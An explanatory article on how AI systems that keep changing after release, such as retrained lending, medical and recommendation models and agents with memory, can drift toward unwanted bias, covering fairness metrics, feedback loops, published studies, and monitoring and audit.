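# Monitoring and independent audit of self-optimising AI systems that drift toward unwanted bias

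## What is a self-optimising AI system, and what does it mean for one to drift toward bias?

A self-optimising AI system is one whose behaviour changes after release. The change can come from retraining on new data, from continuous adjustment toward a reward such as clicks or sales, from stored memory, or from edits the system makes to its own instructions. Banks, hospitals, employers and advertising platforms use these systems to make or support decisions about people. They let the systems change because applicants, patients and markets change, and a model trained on old cases tends to get worse at judging new ones.

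A fairness test before release covers one version of the system and one population. A year later, the system may have changed or may be scoring different people, and the differences in how it treats groups may have grown. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed, over ten years, three models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals. They concluded that one-time checks during development cannot ensure fairness.

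### How a system changes after release

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training it on past cases. If nobody changes the parameters after release, the model is frozen, and an identical loan application gets the same score in November as in March. The system around a frozen model can still change. A lender that raises the score it requires for approval from 600 to 620 changes who gets a loan without retraining the model. It is therefore useful to track updates, meaning any change to the model, its memory, its instructions or its decision threshold that can change the system's outputs.

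In scheduled retraining, the operator replaces or adjusts the model at intervals. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a textbook on AI systems that process personal data, describes two methods. Full retraining builds the model again from scratch, usually on old and new data together. Incremental retraining continues from the existing parameters, which is faster but risks "catastrophic forgetting", where training on new material overwrites earlier learning. According to the chapter, many organisations do a full retrain every month or every year and make incremental updates in between if something urgent comes up.

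Updates can be much rarer than that. Davis and colleagues used a drift detector to determine when to update each model. Over ten years, it triggered two corrections of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the hospital readmission model. Each correction only adjusted how the model's raw scores translate into probabilities, without rebuilding the model.

Online learning changes the parameters as cases arrive, singly or in small groups. It comes closest to what ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, calls continuous learning. AKIT's *continuous learning*, an entry in an Estonian technical dictionary, gives the standard's wording: "incremental training of an AI system that takes place on an ongoing basis" during operation. Most deployed systems that people describe as "learning" instead use batch updates, in which operators collect data, train a new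 version, check it and swap it in. Some companies update their models several times a day, according to *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, another chapter of the same textbook. Even at that pace, each batch update is a discrete step, so an examiner checking for bias can run the old and new versions side by side. Online learning produces a stream of slightly different models, and nobody can go back to an earlier one unless the operator saved a copy.

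Recommendation and ad delivery systems usually optimise a reward. The software picks an item for each viewer, records whether the viewer clicked, watched or bought, and updates its estimate of how well similar items will do with similar viewers. It occasionally shows less-tested items to gather information. The reward alone defines success, and no person labels the right answer in advance. These systems are prone to feedback loops, in which their outputs shape the data they later learn from.

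Language-model agents can change without any training. ISO/IEC (2026) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. In a typical agent, a language model (a model that generates text) runs inside software that lets it search files, call other programs and keep notes. The model's parameters may stay frozen while the agent saves notes from one job and reads them before the next, rewrites its standing instructions (its prompt), or adds a tool. Suppose an agent that screens loan files saves the note "applications from this district usually lack documents". That note can affect how it handles every later file from the district. Read literally, the standard's definition of continuous learning excludes such an agent, because no training takes place. The EU's AI Act uses broader wording, covering systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness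 after deployment".

### Bias, statistical bias and unwanted bias

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "bias" in a neutral sense. Their *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) applies the word to any consistent difference in how some people, groups or objects fare compared with others. By that definition a classifier needs bias to work. A lender's model, for example, must treat likely repayers differently from likely defaulters. Unwanted bias is bias that is not part of the system's intended objectives. The ISO/IEC report gives the example of a CV-screening algorithm that favours years of continuous service and so disadvantages carers returning to work, though nobody set out to exclude them.

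Statistical bias is a separate idea, which the same report defines as a consistent numerical offset between an estimate and the true value. A model that overstates every applicant's risk of default by two points is statistically biased, but the offset is the same for every group. A model can also estimate risk correctly on average in each group and still produce a difference in approvals that the law forbids. Reducing one kind of bias can increase the other, as ISO/IEC acknowledge, for instance when a developer deliberately shifts scores to compensate for a historical disadvantage.

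Tying "unwanted" to the system's objectives leaves a gap, because an objective can itself be unlawful. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) uses "unwanted bias" throughout but does not list it among its defined terms. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that the AI Act does not define bias either. Unwanted bias can be defined more fully as a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups that is not justified by the law, the system's purpose or its stated policy. Under EU law, a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group counts as indirect discrimination, but Meding notes that a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate means can justify it. Measurement can therefore establish that a difference exists and how large it is, but deciding whether the difference is unwanted requires an argument about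 whether it is justified.

### Three ways to measure a disparity

Take a lender that approves 50% of applicants in group A and 40% of applicants in group B. The simplest measure subtracts one rate from the other:

statistical parity difference = P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

That is a disparity gap of 10 percentage points. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses the absolute value of the difference, and the largest one when there are more than two groups. For a system that changes, it is safer to keep the sign as well, because a gap that moves from 5 points in favour of A to 5 points in favour of B has an absolute value of 5 both times and would look unchanged.

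The impact ratio divides instead:

impact ratio = P(approved | B) / P(approved | A) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

When the lender tightens its lending, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates can change while the difference stays the same, or the reverse. If approvals fall from 50% and 40% to 20% and 10%, the difference is still 10 points but the ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If they fall to 25% and 20% instead, the ratio is still 0.8 but the difference halves to 5 points.

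Neither measure takes any account of who would have repaid. Error-rate gaps do. The true-positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that it approves:

true-positive rate gap = P(approved | would repay, A) − P(approved | would repay, B)

false-positive rate gap = P(approved | would default, A) − P(approved | would default, B)

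Suppose 60% of applicants in group A would repay and 40% in group B, figures chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay and approved | 420 | 280 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| Would default and approved | 80 | 120 |
| All approved | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 70% |
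| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |

Both error-rate gaps are zero, and the approval gap is still 10 points. The reason is arithmetical. If *r* is the share of a group that would repay, then

approval rate = *r* × true-positive rate + (1 − *r*) × false-positive rate

With equal error rates in both groups, the approval gap is (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.10. To close it, the lender could approve 100 more people in group B. If all 100 would repay, B's true-positive rate rises from 70% to 95%. If all would default, B's false-positive rate rises from 20% to about 37%. Any mixture opens at least one error gap. As long as repayment rates differ, the approval gap and both error gaps can all be zero only if the model approves good and bad risks at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

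This is a small example of a general result. Meding notes that some fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, which allows "fairness hacking", the practice of picking whichever metric makes the system look fair. The remedy is to choose the metric before looking at the results.

The disagreement also appears in real data. In the 2013 test data of Davis and colleagues, the readmission model was 9.6 points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity (the medical name for the true-positive rate) was 13.8 points lower for women. This means the model missed a larger share of the women who returned to hospital within 30 days than of the men who did, although a hospital that looked only at accuracy would think it served women better. Most patients of either sex do not return within 30 days, so a model can score well on accuracy by getting those cases right.

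Measuring bias by approval rates requires only decisions and group membership, but measuring it by error rates also requires outcomes, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls estimating fairness without labelled outcomes "very challenging" and points to theorems on the limits of what any method can achieve.

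### Data drift, concept drift and bias drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same application now carries a different chance of repayment. Bias drift is a change over time in a disparity gap, caused by the model, the population, or both. Medical researchers mostly say "fairness drift", which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drifting differently across subpopulations. This definition is slightly narrower than bias drift, because an approval gap can change while performance stays the same.

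The lender's approval rates of 50% for group A and 40% for group B could come from a frozen model that does not use group membership. This would happen if the model approved 60% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed applicants in both groups, and if two thirds of applicants in group A but only one third in group B were salaried. If salaried jobs then became scarcer in group B, so that only one applicant in six had one, this data drift alone would cause bias drift, lowering B's approval rate to 35% and widening the gap from 10 to 15 points.

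Concept drift can increase bias without changing the gap in approval rates. With the original mix of jobs, the table above results if 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed would repay. If conditions for small businesses then improve so that 40% of the self-employed would repay, the frozen model still approves the same people as before and rejects all the newly reliable borrowers. Approval rates stay at 50% and 40%, so an operator watching only approvals would see no change. But the true-positive rate, formerly 70% in both groups, falls to 63% in group A and 52.5% in group B, because more of B's applicants are self-employed.

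Updates are the remaining cause. Davis and colleagues attribute fairness drift either to data shifting differently across groups or to the updating process, so retraining may repair a gap or create one. Overall accuracy does not reliably show which has happened, especially when one group is small. Suppose 9,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants belong to group A. In the table, the lender makes the wrong decision for 26% of A and 24% of B, counting both good applicants rejected and bad ones approved.

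| | Wrong decisions in A (of 9,000) | Wrong decisions in B (of 1,000) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2,340 (26%) | 240 (24%) | 74.2% |
| After the update | 2,250 (25%) | 330 (33%) | 74.2% |

The update removes 90 errors in group A and adds 90 in group B. Overall accuracy stays the same, while B's error rate rises by nine points. The proportions are realistic, since men accounted for about ten times as many surgical cases as women in the veterans' data. Averages can also hide ordinary data drift. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites a study in which a dedicated drift detector caught a substantial shift during the COVID-19 pandemic that tracking aggregate accuracy alone missed.

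### Monitoring and audit

Monitoring is repeated measurement by the operator while the system runs. The lender, for example, might measure an approval gap of 10 points in January, 11 in February and 13 in March. In an audit, an auditor judges the system against stated criteria, such as a rule that the gap may not exceed a set size unless the lender can justify it. The auditor may use the operator's monitoring records as evidence, but the records alone don't establish whether the system meets the criteria. ISO/IEC's final draft of the 2024 specification treats an independent audit as a formal check by outside experts, who record whether the system complies with a recognised set of rules. Non-discrimination law can supply those rules.

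*The Gold in Bias* (2026) distinguishes scheduled reassessment, which regularly recalculates fairness metrics on recent data, from monitoring for decay, which checks whether a once-fair model is becoming biased. Neither is an audit by itself, because an operator can do both without stating what result would count as a failure.

People who check products against standards also classify assessments by who carries them out. If a lender buys its scoring model from a software company, the company's own tests are a first-party assessment. The lender's tests of the model are a second-party assessment, because the lender is a customer with an interest in the product. A third-party audit comes from a body independent of both. If the lender builds the model itself, an audit by its own internal audit department is still a first-party assessment, however independent that department is of the engineers.

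An audit's conclusions apply to the versions and period the auditor examined. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends repeating audits after deployment because model updates or drifting data could introduce new biases. That is easy to do for a model that its owner retrains once a year, but a system that changes every hour may have changed several times by the time the auditor signs the report.

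## How can a system that keeps learning become more biased without anyone intending it?

Feedback loops can widen a gap between groups from one update to the next, even when nobody intends it and no single update contains an error. The same kind of loop can also leave the gap unchanged or close it, depending on conditions that an operator can often check.

### Learning only about the people the system selected

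A lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid, so retraining corrects only some of its model's mistakes. If the model underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed applicants, some of them default and the next version scores them lower. If it overestimates the risk, the lender rejects them and collects no evidence about them, so the next version makes the same mistake. Employers have the same problem with people they did not hire. So do ad delivery systems, which can show an ad to some groups more than others and record clicks only from people who saw it.

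Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that forecasts crime to help police decide where to patrol. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn containing balls of a different colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours is therefore both the system's estimate of where crime happens and its rule for sending patrols. The researchers assume that a visiting officer discovers crime at the district's true rate, so the model includes no police prejudice.

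If the two districts have equal crime, patrols settle at a random split between them, not necessarily an even one. The balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each split is. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ slightly, say 11% in district A and 10% in district B, the share of patrols going to A tends to 100%, although A has only 52.4% of the crime.

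A simplified version shows why. Let each cycle's patrols follow the incidents that officers discovered in the cycle before. Discoveries in a district are proportional to its patrols times its crime rate, so

odds of patrolling A next cycle = odds this cycle × (rate in A / rate in B)

If A's rate is 10% higher than B's, the odds in A's favour grow by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. An even split becomes 62% to 38% after five cycles, 72% to 28% after ten, and 87% to 13% after 20, when the odds are 1.1 to the power of 20, or about 6.7 to 1.

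The speed of the feedback loop depends heavily on how much history the software keeps. The 20-cycle figure assumes that it uses only the latest discoveries. If it kept every record, each new discovery would be a smaller fraction of the total, and the records would have to grow about 1,500-fold on average before the odds reached even 2 to 1. Within any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime. Operators discard old data to keep a model current, and this speeds up the loop.

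Records that don't depend on the system's choices slow the drift. Residents, for example, report crimes regardless of where officers are patrolling. If these reports count as much as the crimes officers discover, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives district A about 54% of patrols in the long run, close to the 52.4% that its crime rate warrants. The distortion is larger when the districts differ more. The calculation also optimistically assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, regardless of police presence.

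The researchers' remedy is to correct the records before they reach the software. Suppose 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B. Even if crime is equal in both, officers will discover nine times as many crimes in A as in B. The correction discards a random 90% of A's discoveries and 10% of B's. The remaining discoveries are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B, so the patrol shares cancel and any difference reflects the true crime rates. Dividing each discovery by its district's patrol share has the same effect without discarding data. Survey statisticians call this reweighting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it when some people were more likely than others to enter a sample.

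Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on crime records and drug-use estimates for Oakland, California. In a simulation of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the uncorrected urn model eventually sent every patrol to the top district, which should have received 56.7% of them. The corrected model came close to the right share. They also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial policing system, 300 times. Its patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run without the correction and fluctuated around the right value with it. Because these results come from software and simulated crime, they don't show how strongly the feedback loop operates in a real police force.

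Reweighting works only if everyone has some chance of selection. The urn model occasionally sends the officer to the neglected district, so there are a few discoveries to give more weight. A lender with a fixed cut-off approves nobody below it, so it has no repayment records for those applicants to reweight. Such a lender needs exploration, which means approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and recording whether they repay. In the urn model, choosing the district at random each day would reveal the true rates in the same way. Exploration costs the lender money because many of those loans will default, but without it or some outside source of repayment data, a model that underestimates how likely these applicants are to repay cannot improve.

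### When badly served users leave

People also select themselves. Users of a speech recogniser that misunderstands their accent tend to give up on it, and the next training set then contains less of their speech. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this with one rule for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

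As a system's error for a group of users rises, a smaller share of that group keeps using it. Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average error over all users, so a shrinking group counts for less each time the model is retrained and tends to get worse service.

In the simplest example, everyone in group A needs the answer +1, everyone in group B needs −1, and the model must give everyone the same number. The error is the squared distance between that number and the answer a person needs. When the groups are equal in size, the number that minimises the average error is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37% of each group stay. If chance raises A's share to 55% of users, the best number becomes 0.1, which lowers A's error to 0.81 and raises B's to 1.21. Then 44% of A stay but only 30% of B, and if equal numbers of new users join each group, A's share rises to about 55.5%. The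 drift continues until the model serves A almost perfectly and B's share of the data falls toward zero, even though new users keep joining B.

Hashimoto and colleagues showed that, in general, an equal split is unstable when a change in the mix of users affects each group's error more strongly than the flow of users pulls the mix back. In the example, these two strengths are 4 and 3.4, so the split is unstable. If users were more impatient, and only 22% stayed at an error of 1, new arrivals would outnumber those who stayed by enough to restore the balance. The loop also doesn't start if the model can serve one group better without serving another worse.

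Starting with a fair system gives little protection against later bias. In a simulated classification task, researchers gave a model two groups of equal size and a rule that worked well for both. Random fluctuations eventually upset this balance, and in most runs the model's accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that overall accuracy can improve while this happens, because the badly served group makes up less and less of the total. An operator watching only the average might therefore think the system was improving.

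Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst-served users instead of the average one. It ignores cases with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones, without needing to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation it kept accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also tested it on an autocomplete system by asking online workers to type out tweets in African-American or Standard-American English, which gave them feedback from 1,000 users. With this training method, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%. They simulated the later rounds, in which users would leave. They consider the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the cases with the largest errors may not come from the groups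 that have suffered discrimination.

### When predictions change behaviour

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. A bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and ask where repeated retraining leads. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once the bank uses that model. A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if

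θ* = the parameters with the lowest error on D(θ*)

Retraining on the data that the model brought about then gives back the same model.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. Here γ describes how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β how fast its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these assumptions fails. In one example, the outcome is always the opposite of the model's prediction, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Neural networks generally do not satisfy the assumption about γ, so an operator who uses one has to check whether retraining converges.

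A stable point can be unfair, because its definition mentions only error. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay if the bank used no model, a gap of 20 points. Suppose also that the bank's terms follow its predictions, so that each point of predicted gap adds 0.3 points to the real one:

real gap = 20 + 0.3 × predicted gap

A model that has correctly learned the original 20-point gap widens the real gap to 26 points. Repeated retraining on the new outcomes widens it to 27.8, then 28.3, until it settles at 20 / (1 − 0.3) = 28.6 points. These figures come from a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues, with group membership replacing the coin's one feature. At the stable point, the model predicts repayment rates of 64.3% and 35.7%, which match the actual rates, so a check of predictions against outcomes would find no error.

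The effect can also shrink the gap. If the bank offered budgeting help to applicants with low scores, and this help cut the real gap by 0.3 points for each point of predicted gap, the gap would settle at 20 / 1.3 = 15.4 points.

Planning for the effect does not solve the problem if the bank cares only about accuracy. If the bank could foresee how outcomes would respond and chose the parameters with the lowest eventual error, in the 20-point example it would predict a gap of 50 points and bring about one of 35, because outcomes are easier to predict when the groups are further apart. Stability does not even guarantee a low eventual error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the worst choice available.

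Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, describe two more ways a stable point can be unfair. In the first, people leave when the model serves them worse than the other group, and a population initially split 70% to 30% between two groups ends up with only the larger one. In the second, both groups stay and are equally qualified, but members of group A have more means to raise their scores, for instance by paying for coaching. Retraining raises the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.625 to keep out unqualified members of A. The model is then 100% accurate for A and 88% accurate for B. Every error in B is a qualified person turned away, so B's true-positive rate is only about 76%.

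Jin and colleagues show that common versions of two remedies, adding a fairness penalty each time the model retrains and giving more weight to the disadvantaged group, can stop retraining from converging. These include distributionally robust optimisation, which stabilised the system in the simulations of Hashimoto and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because the earlier one concerns a model in which people only join or leave, but they mean that a remedy for one feedback loop can disturb another. Jin and colleagues propose different penalties that keep the convergence guarantee. Feedback loops also matter legally, since Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, count them among the causes of the data shifts that robust systems must withstand.

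### When a model trains on its own output

Language models can train on text that they or earlier models produced. An agent that rereads its own saved notes does something similar. Researchers first studied how this affects quality. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models that train on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare cases in the original data. Part of this loss is due to chance. If 1% of biographies describe people from a small group and a model generates 200 biographies at that rate, there is a 13% chance that none of them describes anyone from the group. A successor trained only on those 200 would then have no examples of the group to learn from.

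*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that recursive training loops disproportionately erode the representation of minorities. It also explains that collapse can be avoided, as several groups had established by 2024, by adding fresh human data in each round or by adding to the old data instead of replacing it.

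Strengthening stereotypes is a separate problem from losing rare cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examines how a model inherits bias from training on model-generated text. It traces the effects to three mismatches: the generating model's answers differ from the values people express, it writes unevenly about different groups, and its text differs from real text.

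In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked bias in a language model trained repeatedly on its own output. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them. They repeated this cycle five times. In one setup, the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. In each round, the researchers either continued training the latest model or restarted from an earlier one. They then had each model identify the profession in unseen human biographies and compared the true-positive rates for men and women. Their gap score averages the squared differences over professions, so it is not in percentage points.

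| Gap score after round | 0 (human data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing openings, continued training | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completing openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Writing from examples, continued training | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Writing from examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

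The gap rose in the first round in all four versions and followed existing stereotypes, as the model got relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. With completed openings and continued training, SoFA, a separate score for gender stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, which the model had largely written itself.

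Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, barely moved from 42.1% to 42.0%, but by the fifth round it had dropped to 32.1%. They also report that restarting weakens the effect. This holds for completed openings but not for biographies written from examples, where continued training brought the gap almost back to where it began. That is probably because the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve, and a model that performs badly for every group can have a small gap. In the version where the gap rose most, another stereotype measure ended slightly below its starting value.

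The openings contained 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the real biographies averaged 78, so every round still included a substantial amount of human text. The gap grew despite this. Keeping some human data may prevent collapse without preventing bias, although results from one small model and one dataset are not enough to establish this. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, still leaves open whether generated data compounds bias or only makes it harder to detect.

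### When people absorb a system's bias

Many systems learn from human judgements, such as a loan officer's decisions or a doctor's diagnoses. If the people making those judgements also see the system's output, its bias can influence them and so enter the next training set. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the steps of this loop in experiments with 1,401 participants.

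In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups. They then showed the network's answers to 50 new people, who had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing them. During the experiment the figure averaged 56.3%, and in the last block it reached 61.4%.

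Participants answered before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so the increase came from bias they had picked up in earlier trials, not from simple copying. When other people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. Participants who learned from the original judgements answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the people they learned from, and a third set of people who saw those answers stayed at 51.5%. Both the answers and their believed source affected the bias. It rose when participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and when they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, though in both cases less than when they knew they were seeing the network's answers.

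Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In a task about the direction of moving dots, practice with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they again answered first. Participants noticed this influence more than that of a biased algorithm, although the two influences were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. When participants chose the most likely financial manager from a line-up of six people, they picked a white man 32.4% of the time before viewing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. People who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

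The experiments cover both halves of the loop, but the researchers never retrained the network on responses from people it had influenced, so it is unknown whether a second cycle would add as much bias as the first. They also did not test how long the effect lasts. When people worked alone, their bias tended to fade with practice, which suggests that breaks from the system might help.

### Amplifying a disparity or reproducing it

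A model that learns from unequal data can preserve the inequality or, when retrained on its own labels, make it worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. Suppose a model cannot tell nurses from doctors in unclear cases. If it always picks the likelier label, it labels everyone in those cases a nurse, and retraining on those labels increases the imbalance. If it picks labels at random in the proportions of the training data, it labels two thirds of them nurses, and the imbalance stays the same. The paper calls a training method "consistently calibrated" if it produces models whose outputs match the training data in this way.

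Amplification can be the more accurate choice. Labelling every unclear case a nurse is correct 67% of the time, while assigning labels at random in the right proportions is correct only 56% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the amplifying model, and a lender would struggle to defend approving people by lottery just to keep the proportions right. A better remedy is to collect information that makes fewer cases unclear.

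In an additional test, Glickman and Sharot trained their network on correct labels, except that they switched 3% of them toward "more sad", and its answers leaned toward "more sad" by exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, a bias of 50 points. Training on the human judgements, which were right 63% of the time, produced a bias of 15 points. The tilt in the training data was about the same in all three cases, but the network relied on it more when the labels had less to do with the faces.

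A model can also use group membership in place of information it lacks. *Position* cites 2022 work by Hall and colleagues, which found that models amplify bias mainly when they can recognise a person's group more easily than the thing they are supposed to predict. If an application form reveals group membership clearly and creditworthiness only vaguely, a lender's model is likely to rely on group membership.

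Over several updates, whether a model amplifies bias also depends on the baseline. In the banking example with the 28.6-point gap, the model at the stable point reproduces the current data, so a comparison with last month's outcomes would show no amplification. But the gap was 20 points before the bank used the model, so it has grown by 8.6 points. The bank can measure that growth only if it kept its records from before the release or has outcomes from people whom the model's predictions did not affect.

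## What has been measured when deployed systems changed?

Few published studies follow bias in a live system from one update to the next, partly because some kinds of system seldom learn after release. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found reports of retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved.

Researchers therefore rely mostly on substitutes. Some replay old records through a model and update it as an operator would have. Others build an agent and put it through simulated use. A replay uses data from real people and outcomes, but nobody acted on the model's predictions, so feedback loops could not operate. A simulation can include a feedback loop, but the researchers decide what goes into it.

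### Ten years of surgical records

Davis and colleagues retrospectively tested models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million US veterans. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them on each quarter's operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and corrected the other when a drift detector found that predicted risks no longer matched outcomes across the whole patient population. Neither the detector nor the corrections took account of race or sex, which is how hospitals usually maintain such models.

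In the frozen models, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Updating affected each model differently, and other gaps followed different patterns.

| Gap | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
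| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 5% risk of pneumonia, about five of them should get it. The frozen pneumonia model's calibration held steady for women but worsened for men, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates corrected the predictions for men, by far the larger group, and so preserved the original gap. An auditor who looked only at the size of the gap would have preferred the frozen model, although it was worse for men and no better for women.

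In the 2013 test data, all three models were more accurate for women, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, so a wider gap meant that accuracy for men had fallen further behind. The pneumonia model started out 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and its accuracy then declined faster for Black patients. The gap would therefore have closed and then reopened in the other direction, which is visible only if the gap is recorded as positive or negative.

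Updates can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Over the years, the frozen readmission model identified a growing share of the patients who returned to hospital. The corrections restored the model's overall accuracy but lowered that share to below its starting level.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They ran many statistical tests without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual, and their estimates for women are imprecise because few of the patients were women. In their discussion, they credit updating with narrowing the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes, but their own test found no such effect. Because the corrections did not rebuild the models, the results may not apply to an operator who retrains from scratch. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that a procedure designed to keep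 a model accurate on average will also keep disparities small.

### Retraining on all the records or only the latest

Operators who retrain a model must decide how much old data to keep. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies on glucose-monitor records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model had to predict which weeks would bring more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers split each of four datasets into six successive periods. After each period, they retrained the model on all the data so far, on the latest period alone, or on a random sample of all the data so far, about the size of one period. Under the fourth policy, they never retrained it.

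Bilionis and colleagues write that training on the latest period alone "consistently amplified subgroup disparities", but their averages do not show a consistent increase. The table gives the gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest period only | Random sample of all periods | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
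| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Caregiver's income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Training on the latest period produced the largest gap for age but the smallest for sex. Not retraining produced the largest gaps for sex and education and tied for the largest for income. Old records helped more consistently, since both policies that drew on all periods had smaller gaps than no retraining in every row. The random sample was only as large as one period's data, so the benefit seems to come from covering a longer time rather than from having more data.

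Differences of a few points mean little here because the samples were small and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 patients, so a model trained on one period learned from roughly 16 to 30 people on average. The paper also reports gaps as absolute values, which chance tends to inflate in small groups (Ceross and Zhu, 2026, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*).

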